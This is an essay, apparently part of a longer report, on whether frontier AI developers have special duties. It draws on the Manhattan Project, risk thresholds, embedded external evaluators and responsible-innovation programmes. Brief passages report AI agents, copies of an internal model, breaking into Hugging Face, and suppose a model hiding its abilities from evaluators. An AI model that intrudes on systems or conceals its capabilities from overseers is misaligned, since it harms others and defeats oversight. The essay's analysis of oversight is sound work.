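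Contractualists may not be able to use these figures, because someone who never exists has no complaint. Utilitarians who care about total well-being can, but they must also count the benefits AI might bring to later generations. People who base their objection on a duty not to cause harm face another problem. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The paralysis argument* that everyday actions have major long-term effects that nobody can foresee. They argue that ordinary constraints against doing harm would then require us, absurdly, to do as little as possible. A critic of AI companies therefore can't object merely that their work might harm someone in the distant future, since everyday actions such as shopping might do so too.

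### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The makers of the atomic bomb faced a similar decision. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered physicists in Berkeley to study bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hydrogen in the oceans might react too.

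Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of this part of the project. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He wrote that they agreed never to build the bomb unless the calculations led to a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely. The physicists kept checking the problem, and in July 1945 they tested the first bomb in New Mexico. According to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets the evening before the test. They could bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

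The best-known written calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen would react extremely readily, and still found that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

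The figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. As far as historians know, Compton did not correct her in the three years before he died. But the figure doesn't match his memoir, and the 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe, replying in 1976 to an article that repeated the story, denied that there had ever been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have been giving a rough idea of how sure he had wanted to be.

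If Compton did use this limit, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. A 1 per cent risk is more than 3,000 times as large as this limit. The limit would also have been hard to apply, because the chance that the physicists had made a mistake was surely greater than three in a million. In 1954 American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Hansson makes the same point about experts in general, and for everyone else the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk.

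The physicists took the danger seriously, and their conclusion was correct. But a few officials and scientists decided in secret, for everyone on earth, how much certainty was enough. Wartime secrecy may excuse them for not consulting the public. Frontier developers have less of an excuse, since their leaders discuss the danger in newspapers. They also have no equation like the one that compared heat gained with heat lost. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful system. That figure would depend on much less settled science than the calculations of the 1940s did.

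### How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Regulators of other technologies set limits far below 1 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If a 1 per cent extinction risk is spread evenly over ten years, each person's annual risk is ten times the first limit and a thousand times the second. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a plane would have to fly continuously for more than a thousand years to reach a 1 per cent chance of such a failure.

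Patients often accept surgery with more than a 1 per cent chance of death, so a risk of that size isn't always unreasonable. But a patient weighs the operation against her own illness and can refuse it. Hansson warns that the usual limits show which risks people accept, not which risks are morally acceptable. Still, a company that wants to impose a risk far above those limits on everyone should have to explain why AI should be an exception.

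AI companies mostly express their limits as capability thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, and rarely as probabilities of harm. Thresholds are easier to test than the probability of extinction, but they don't determine how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Some companies treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others treat it as a reason to add protections. Many leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to cover mistakes in testing and later improvements in the model.

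Another common method is to measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some existing level. This method suits a company that says others would build the technology anyway. But if every company compares its next model with its rivals' latest ones, each can truthfully report a small increase while total risk keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who compare this to slowly boiling a frog.

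Some researchers have proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is below an agreed limit. The 1946 report on the atmosphere was similar. Somebody has to choose the limit, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it may create false confidence when the technology is new.

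In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration chooses the acceptable level of risk, not manufacturers, but most AI companies choose their own. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to consult the public or panels of affected groups, but they treat the choice of criteria as an open problem. Having a public authority choose would be an improvement, since a company that profits from a risk is badly placed to decide how much of it other people should bear. But an American regulator would answer to only about 4 per cent of the people whom extinction would kill. An international agreement could represent many more of them, though some governments represent their own citizens poorly. Neither arrangement would give each person a veto, but both would give most people more say than a company's board does.

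### Whose duty it is

Everyone has a general duty not to impose an unreasonable risk of extinction. Playing Russian roulette on an unwilling person is just as wrong with a borrowed gun as with one the player made. Two equally capable laboratories both have this duty, even if one trains dangerous models and the other only studies them, but the laboratory that trains them is much more likely to breach it.

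Developers have a duty to justify the risk to the people they would endanger, even if they hold no office, belong to no profession and have made no promise. The duty applies even before they train anything. They have to justify themselves to far more people than most of us do only because they propose to endanger far more people. A government that ordered or approved the same training run would owe those people a justification too.

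## Duties that come from knowledge and control

A developer can't justify a risk to the people it endangers without knowing how large the risk is, and it usually knows more about its own models than anyone outside does. It can also retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off. Many people think developers owe more for these reasons. On this view they have a control-based duty, which falls on someone because they know most about a danger or can best prevent it. ("Control" here means power over events, not the mental capacity that Hart had in mind.)

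Suppose a woman runs a dam above a town. She inherited it, but only she has seen the cracks in the wall and only she can open the gates. If the wall might give way tonight, she must warn the town and lower the water, even though somebody else built the dam.

### Ability, vulnerability and parenthood

The simplest explanation of her duty is that she can prevent the flood. Scientific American's *Scientists' powers and ways they shouldn't use them* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette. Scientists have training and equipment that let them discover things other people can't, such as the cause of an outbreak. Shrader-Frechette concludes that they must not do research that puts people at unjustified risk, and that they must use their powers for the public good. She adds that leaving some research undone can endanger the public too.

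Bridgman objected to arguments like this on the grounds that a person's ability gives society no right to their labour. The objection has some force against a duty based on ability alone. For example, a brilliant chemist who would rather be a gardener doesn't wrong the people whose diseases she might have cured.

*The Vulnerability Principle* describes Robert Goodin's view that we acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are "specially vulnerable or in some way dependent" on our choices and actions. The town depends on the dam keeper in this way, but the patients depend on the chemist no more than on a thousand other people. According to the publisher's summary of Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, these responsibilities extend well beyond the people to whom we have promised something. This helps explain why AI companies could have duties to the farmer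 in Bolivia, who has never heard of their commitments but whose life may depend on their decisions.

The philosopher Hans Jonas based responsibility on power over the future. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human power reached little further. Ploughs and fishing nets left nature much as it was. He thought people became responsible for the whole biosphere once technology gave them the power to damage it. His later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* treats the relation between parent and child as the archetype of responsibility. A newborn can offer nothing in return, but her helplessness is enough to oblige her parents. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, calls this a reversal of older theories, because those theories required subjects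 to justify themselves to God or a sovereign, while Jonas requires the powerful to justify themselves to the vulnerable.

*The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), an essay on Jonas's book of the same name, quotes his central rule that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". This rule fits extinction better than contractualism does. Contractualists struggle to object on behalf of people who will never exist, but Jonas requires that human life continue whether or not anyone is left to object.

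Applying his model to a company has drawbacks. Parents are entitled to make decisions for a baby, and a developer that saw itself as humanity's parent might feel entitled to make them for adults who can speak for themselves. Jonas was also writing mainly about humanity's collective power, which he thought mattered more than any individual's deed, and he thought morality had to govern technology through public policy. His argument therefore supports laws about AI at least as strongly as it supports a special duty for developers.

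### What the duties require

The dam keeper has to investigate, because she can't protect the town from cracks she has never looked for. She should test the gates before the spring floods, while a failure would still be harmless. She must warn the residents, who can't leave in time if they don't know about the danger. She should disclose her measurements to engineers who might correct her mistakes and to officials who could order an evacuation. She has to keep the gates in working order, since the other precautions would achieve much less if she couldn't lower the water.

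A developer has the same five duties, though in its case warning and disclosure are easy to confuse. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that AI might kill everyone has warned the public, but has disclosed almost nothing that would let anyone check how likely this is or whether the company's precautions are adequate. Keeping the means to stop can be the most expensive duty. It may require a developer to withhold a model's weights, or to keep hospitals and power companies from becoming so dependent on it that nobody dares to switch it off.

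### Whether ignorance is an excuse

A duty based on knowledge seems to reward people who avoid learning about dangers. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. One tests its model thoroughly, discovers that it could help someone make a virus, and has to warn people and delay the release. The other runs no tests and releases its model on schedule. It would be perverse to say that the second developer did nothing wrong because it didn't know about the danger.

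The usual reply is that people have a prior duty to find out. This duty comes from their control, not from what they already know. The dam keeper is holding back a lake, which is reason enough to inspect the wall. Jonas calls knowledge a "prime duty" for people with modern technological power and says that ignorance no longer excuses them. He also thinks our ability to predict effects will always lag behind our ability to produce them, so recognising our ignorance is part of the duty to know. A developer that has looked for dangerous behaviour and found none should therefore remember how much its tests could have missed.

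The duty to find out applies only when there is some sign of danger. Otherwise, nobody could buy a house without surveying every hill above it. Frontier developers have had many such signs, including their own leaders' statements. Lawmakers can accidentally weaken the duty by requiring companies to publish the dangers they find without requiring them to look. The most careful company will then have the most embarrassing findings to publish, which gives companies a reason to look less.

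### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a company that looks carefully for possible harms may be looking too early to find them. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and by then, in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, "control has become costly and slow". Americans, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to reduce their emissions.

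*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often have familiar dangers. For example, chemists can usually work out what a factory's fumes will do, even when its process is new. Nuclear power and aviation have less familiar dangers, but competent organisations run them at a limited number of sites or with standardised designs, and engineers can add several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, whereas coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. The article's hardest cases include dangers with newly discovered causes and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined.

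Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies, with very large data centres, can train the most capable models. But its capabilities are about as diffuse as a technology's can be, and developers replace their models too quickly to gain decades of experience with a stable design. The article also says that letting regulation catch up later works only if the damage is gradual and reversible, so this approach can't work for extinction.

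The dilemma is least severe for a developer that has trained a model but hasn't released it. The developer can already study the model, and no customers depend on it yet. Almost nobody else is in this position, and the developer loses much of the advantage once it releases the model. It therefore has a strong reason to run the most demanding tests before release, although a model can also cause harm during testing.

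Developers are under pressure to interpret ambiguous test results optimistically when a profitable release is at stake, which is a reason not to leave the interpretation of those tests entirely to them. The article describes research on a similar problem in fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish it is safe to catch and political pressure favours optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too many. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct rather than relying on better prediction. His advice supports the duty to keep the means to stop even when a developer's tests have found nothing wrong.

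### What 272 experts thought

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the most detailed evidence of who AI experts think should deal with these dangers. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research. They answered in three rounds from September to November 2025 and could change their ratings in the later rounds. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

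Survey respondents rated seven kinds of actor from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". The definition of responsibility combined obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm).

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. The experts reached consensus about developers on most risks, meaning that over 60 per cent chose the median rating and at least 90 per cent were within a point of it. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power or data received comparatively low ratings for both.

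In their comments, one expert held developers primarily responsible because "they decide the model design". Another thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because governments ultimately have to protect the public.

A survey like this is good evidence about who can make a model safer, because experts know who has the skills, but it is weaker evidence about who is obliged to. A survey of American electrical engineers in 1912 might well have found broad agreement that their first duty was to their employers, but their agreement would not have made it true. Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative and that more data won't settle it. The experts also mostly rated other people's duties, since only nine of them worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government.

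The experts gave one rating for all three parts of the definition together, and causal influence is ambiguous. The study explains it in one place as whose failure to act would let the harm happen, and in another as who causes or contributes to the harm. A theory of what makers owe has to distinguish failing to catch a falling child, which fits the first description, from pushing him, which fits the second. Still, a developer that denies any special responsibility is disagreeing with most people who study AI risk, and ought to explain why.

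### Governments and chip makers

The main objection to control-based duties is that they don't single out the people who created the danger. A government can ban a model's training run, and a chip maker can refuse to sell the hardware for it, though neither makes the model.

Developers usually know more than either, but they can pass their knowledge on. If a developer gave a rival laboratory everything it had on a dangerous model, including the weights, test results and passwords, both laboratories would have the same control-based duty. Similarly, if the dam keeper sells the dam and tells the buyer about the cracks, most of her duty passes to him.

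Goodin (1988) argues in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* that special responsibilities are often ways of assigning everyone's general duties to particular agents, who can carry them out more effectively. States look after their own citizens, for example, but other states must help refugees whom no state protects. Similarly, we might assign the duty to test a model to its developer, who is best placed to do it, and expect governments to step in if the developer doesn't. The developer's duty would be real even though it didn't come from making the model.

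Governments and chip makers also have a cruder kind of control. A chip maker can stop a customer from expanding but usually can't tell whether a particular training run is producing something dangerous. A government has the authority to intervene but may not know when to. Their power therefore gives developers more reason to share what they know.

### Letting outsiders in

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing more of that knowledge with outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion.

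Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

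Even narrow categories of redaction can remove a great deal of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. That may be a sound safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

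OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to give them further access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

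Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI never intended to release, so under these terms the public wouldn't see Transluce's results on such a model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI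 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this view.

These arrangements give evaluators knowledge but leave the decision to stop with the company. On the argument from knowledge, an evaluator who discovers a serious danger has a duty to warn people, even though she had no part in making the model. A developer that takes its own duty to warn seriously should not ask her to sign an agreement that would prevent this.

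## Responsible research and innovation and its record

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a policy approach that aims to involve outsiders earlier than outside evaluators, who usually arrive after a company has decided what to build. Innovators who follow it try to anticipate the effects of their work, consult the public and change course in response. The European Commission has promoted RRI since 2011, so there is now some evidence of what happens when innovators try to make their wider duties routine.

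### From the genome project to Brussels

James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project in the United States, set aside part of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, such as whether an insurer could refuse a customer because of her genes. This programme, known as ELSI, received 3 to 5 per cent of the project's funding each year. Critics complained that it kept the ethicists outside the science, because the people developing a genetic test didn't have to read any warning the ethicists published about it.

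European officials were more worried about public trust. *An unfinished journey?* (2021), by Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, recounts that after mad cow disease and the fight over genetically modified crops, the Commission wanted to hear from citizens while a new technology was still being developed. It started with nanotechnology, and its code of conduct for that field included the principle that researchers and their organisations should remain "accountable for the social, environmental and human health impacts" of their work on present and future generations. Owen and colleagues describe this principle as contested. It is close to the duty that Bridgman thought science could not survive.

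In May 2011 the Commission held a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation" (RRI). Few delegates had heard of it, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it. René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, circulated the definition that is now quoted most often. He called RRI a "process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making innovation and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. A drug company would not meet this definition if it consulted patients but dismissed their views.

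Von Schomberg's definition doesn't single out makers. He had earlier written of "collective co-responsibility", which the company would share with patients, regulators and voters. The company might welcome this, since it is easy to leave a shared duty to someone else. But innovators have to do most of the responding, because they control the product. Patients can only tell the company what they want and rely on it to change the drug.

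Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a more practical version with four tasks in 2013. Suppose a laboratory wants to breed a blight-resistant potato.

- **Anticipate.** The researchers ask what might happen if the potato succeeds, for example if its genes spread to wild plants or only large farms can afford the seed.
- **Reflect.** They examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that farmers mainly want higher yields.
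- **Include.** They put these questions to farmers, shoppers and people who live near the test fields.
- **Respond.** They change the potato, or the project, because of what they have learned.

Responding is the most demanding of these tasks, and a laboratory could do the other three thoroughly without changing anything. The framework is partly a response to the Collingridge dilemma, since a laboratory that keeps asking these questions can change course before farmers depend on the potato. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, adopted a version of the framework as policy a year later.

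The Commission instead divided RRI into six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access to publications, and governance. According to Owen and colleagues, these were largely the headings of an existing programme, so officials could carry on with familiar work under a new name. Officials soon dropped governance because they found it too hard to implement. The Commission had considered four options for RRI, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative, and had chosen "improved business as usual".

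The keys are worthwhile, but they have little to do with whether a technology is dangerous. The potato laboratory could hire equal numbers of men and women, publish its papers free of charge and visit local schools without asking what its potato would do to wild plants.

### Answering for what nobody could foresee

Around 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons as a coolant for refrigerators. They seemed a great improvement, because the gases then in use could poison people or catch fire. In 1974, thirty years after Midgley died, two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. Almost nobody would blame Midgley for this, but under RRI, innovators are supposed to care about such effects.

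The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand ask in *Varieties of responsibility* (2018) whether innovators can have these additional responsibilities. One problem is that the responsibilities are hard to allocate, because many people contribute to an innovation and its effects on society come through long chains of events that nobody can predict. Part of their solution is that innovators can be responsible for the process of innovation as well as its outcomes. Midgley wasn't to blame for the damage to the ozone layer, but we can still ask whether he and his employers tried to find out where the gas went when it leaked, and whether they would have listened to someone who knew.

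Grunwald (2011) argues in *Responsible Innovation* that a claim about responsibility is incomplete unless it specifies the quality of the available knowledge about consequences. A manufacturer that sold the coolant in 1935 and one that sold it in 1980 did the same thing, but the second knew about the danger to the ozone layer. In a later chapter on risks from new technologies, including AI, van de Poel and Sand note that some risks may be impossible to know about before they occur. Like Oppenheimer's argument, this can't excuse frontier developers for dangers they already test for.

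Blame can also discourage learning. A company that expects a lawsuit for every defect it finds has a reason to stop looking for them. Van de Poel and Sand think that different kinds of responsibility need not conflict, since blame, compensation and giving an account of oneself serve different functions. In American aviation, for example, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and a pilot who does so usually escapes a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Airlines must still compensate passengers who are hurt.

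Van de Poel and Sand also distinguish holding people responsible from their taking responsibility. Innovators may take on more than anyone could demand of them, which philosophers call supererogatory. This idea fits a retired chemist who spends years cleaning up a pollutant she invented in good faith. But it weakens RRI as a source of duties. If the extra responsibilities are supererogatory, a company that declines them wrongs nobody, though it is less admirable than it could be. A critic who thinks developers must anticipate and consult needs one of the other arguments, such as the duty to justify a risk to the people who bear it.

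### The balloon that never flew

SPICE was a British project to study whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. EPSRC granted it £1.6 million after a 2010 workshop. Most of the work took place on computers and in laboratories, but the team also planned a field test. A balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and the team would pump about 150 litres of water through it, Cressey reported in *Canceled* (2012).

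The water could not have affected the climate, but EPSRC still put the test through a "stage-gate", a review the team had to pass before spending money on the next step. According to Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, the review panel, which Macnaghten chaired, was satisfied in 2011 that the test was safe and legal. But it wanted more work on how the team would explain the test, consider the possible uses of the technology and find out what the public thought. Meanwhile, environmental groups were campaigning against the test.

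In May 2012 the team called off the balloon launch. The people involved gave different reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Matt Watson, who led the project, mentioned the lack of international rules for such experiments. He thought it was "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment" but found the test somewhat premature, though he said many of his colleagues would disagree. He also mentioned a patent application for a similar way of delivering particles. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, and Peter Davidson, an adviser at the 2010 workshop, had filed it before anyone proposed SPICE, but most of the team learned of it only a year into the project. Watson said it caused many of them "significant discomfort".

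Hunt gave a simpler explanation, that EPSRC hadn't given permission and the team had waited long enough. Peter Cox, who had directed the workshop, said the uncleared stage-gate alone was reason enough to postpone the test. Since the test was useful only while the rest of the project was running, a long postponement amounted to cancelling it.

The cancelled balloon test is probably the best evidence that RRI can stop something, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the patent, the team might have finished its consultations and flown the balloon. The team also lost little by giving up the test, because nearly all the other work continued. EPSRC could insist on a review because it was funding the project. Nobody outside a frontier developer controls its money in this way, except perhaps its investors, who have not usually asked for public consultation.

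SPICE also shows how a review of this kind differs from a safety check. The panel was worried about where the research might lead, whereas a safety check would have considered only the water and approved the test. A developer that tests whether its latest model is safe to release, but never asks whether it should be building towards systems more capable than people, is leaving out the kind of question that delayed SPICE.

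The question remained open in British science after the cancellation. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public funder, announced nearly £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. It required environmental assessments and local consultation before those experiments. Hunt had argued in 2012 that geoengineering would be cheap enough for some country to try it anyway, so responsible researchers should study it in advance. This is a version of the replaceability argument, although the argument is a better defense of research into whether a technology is dangerous than of deploying the technology.

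### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University tried a gentler method than a stage-gate. In his Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project, ten doctoral students in the social sciences and humanities each joined two laboratories in similar fields but different places, usually different countries. A typical stay lasted twelve weeks. The US National Science Foundation awarded the project $540,000 over three years from April 2009, according to CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, which works out at $27,000 for each of the 20 studies.

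The students observed the scientists and regularly discussed their current decisions with them. If a chemist was choosing a solvent, for example, the student would ask what had prompted the choice, what else she could use, what she was taking into account and what might result. *Socio-technical Integration Research* calls this "midstream modulation". It happens after a funder has approved a project but before there is a product, when a scientist can still make small changes. The students were not supposed to tell the scientists what to do.

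Many scientists began by denying that they made decisions. Fisher and Guston's *STIR* (2012) reports that a laboratory director told one student, Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." After working through the questions, one researcher in the study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another scientist told a student that there were no politics in the laboratory, then looked at his own technical diagram and began pointing to them. One director half-jokingly complained, "you make us think about things we are not supposed to think about."

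These changes are small, but they matter for responsibility. Much dangerous work consists of obvious next steps, and an engineer who believes she is only taking the next one won't ask whether she should. The project's organisers also say that some researchers changed their methods and research directions. The team told the National Science Foundation in its conclusions that scientific creativity and responsiveness to society could reinforce each other, and recommended regular conversations about concrete research rather than general lectures on ethics.

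The evidence has limits. The laboratories had agreed to host a social scientist, so they were probably more open to the idea than most. The students who held the conversations also recorded their effects, and much of what they recorded was a change in how people talked. Fisher and Guston say only that the findings are "in some cases strongly suggestive". The studies can't show whether a laboratory would give up a valuable project after such a conversation, because the method wasn't intended to make it do so.

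Like Fisher's students, the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 work among the people they study. But they look for evidence of danger and publish some of what they find, while the students mainly helped scientists examine their own choices. A developer could use both. An evaluator might find that a model is hiding its abilities, and someone like Conley might get the engineers to notice that they had decided to carry on.

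### What Horizon 2020 could measure

The largest trial of RRI was Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission earmarked €462 million for its science-and-society programme, which had funded some 150 RRI projects by 2020. The sum was large for the field but only about 0.6 per cent of Horizon 2020's budget, a much smaller share than ELSI had received from the genome project.

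The Commission also paid for a study called MoRRI to measure progress. Over three and a half years, its researchers surveyed scientists, funders, universities and companies, and collected other data from each member state. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers began with more than 36 indicators and found 25 that worked well. The countries fell into four groups. Germany, France, Britain and six others scored above average on most measures, while a group including Austria, Ireland and Greece scored below average on most.

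The meaning of the scores is less clear. The group of countries that includes Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia did well on actual gender equality in science but poorly on policies to promote it. Peter and colleagues suggest that institutions may not adopt policies for a problem they don't have. The group that includes Germany, France and Britain did well overall but was below average on actual gender equality. A country can therefore score highly for effort and poorly for results, or the reverse. If RRI indicators for a dangerous technology worked in the same way, a laboratory that held many public meetings could outscore one that had chosen a safer design without publicizing it.

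The evidence of benefits came largely from researchers' own opinions. Among scientific benefits, researchers particularly mentioned greater visibility in the research community and new research topics, neither of which shows that anyone outside the community was better off. Peter and colleagues recommended that future studies trace observable benefits to particular activities instead of measuring perceptions. They also found that institutions matter a great deal, because researchers did more when their employer offered funding or dedicated staff. Younger researchers in particular already had too many other tasks.

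Defenders of RRI can fairly answer that institutions change slowly and that prevented disasters can't be counted. These points explain why the evidence is weak, but they don't make it stronger. Midstream changes to research, such as switching to a safer solvent, should still be fairly easy to record within a year or two.

In *Participation in monitoring and evaluation for RRI*, Monsonís-Payá, Iñigo and Blok (2023) reviewed 25 approaches to evaluating RRI and found that outsiders usually became involved late, after researchers had decided what to evaluate and why. They find it striking that the Commission's call for the MoRRI study didn't ask for outsiders to be involved, although public engagement was one of the Commission's own keys to RRI. The Commission later funded a successor, SUPER MoRRI, to develop a new monitoring framework, as described in Leiden Madtrics' *A monitoring and evaluation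 framework for responsibility in R&I*.

A smaller study, *Toward institutionalization of responsible research and innovation* (2024), used workshops and 54 interviews to examine how nine Spanish technology centres, which do research for local companies, chose their own priorities. The centres readily agreed on environmental sustainability and gender diversity, which their funders and regulators increasingly required. They agreed less readily on engaging stakeholders. Some centres, such as those in food, thought this was essential, while others, such as those in information technology, gave it less priority.

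Owen and colleagues, who helped found RRI, describe its adoption across European institutions as patchy. RRI's social scientists often worked alongside a technical project without becoming part of it, much as ELSI researchers had. Owen and colleagues think RRI's most lasting achievement may be the community of people who learned to do this work.

Political support had already weakened. Von Schomberg left the department responsible for RRI in 2012, and a new research commissioner in 2015 preferred "open science", which mainly means sharing data and publications early. RRI remains an objective in the legal text of Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, but the dedicated science-and-society programme has ended. Applicants now earn part of their score for scientific excellence by explaining how they will practise open science. This gives them a real incentive to share, but it may be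 the wrong one for dangerous work, because sharing a method for making viruses more infectious also counts as open science.

### Impact statements and ethics staff in AI

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact on society. The organisers sent 13 of roughly 9,500 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. The next year they replaced the statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the 2020 statements, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

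Another leading conference, ICML, still required an impact statement in 2025, but it offered authors a standard sentence for ordinary cases. The sentence acknowledges that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This means that mathematicians don't have to invent social effects for a theorem, but it also lets anyone else meet the requirement in a few seconds. Even a careful statement comes too late to change much, because authors write it after finishing the research.

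Stanford University intervened earlier, before projects were funded. Researchers who applied for grants from one of its main AI programmes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, then discuss this with a panel before receiving any money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 on the first 41 proposals. In their surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The researchers were judging their own work, but influence on a design is closer to responding than anything in most impact statements. As with SPICE, the reviewers had some power because funding depended on their review.

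European funders have attached similar work to computing projects. Owen and colleagues describe RRI projects in robotics and the internet of things that had modest budgets and ran alongside the main research consortia, but did not create a self-sustaining culture. Britain's EPSRC still expects applicants to consider responsible innovation. Neither arrangement affects a company that trains models with its own revenue.

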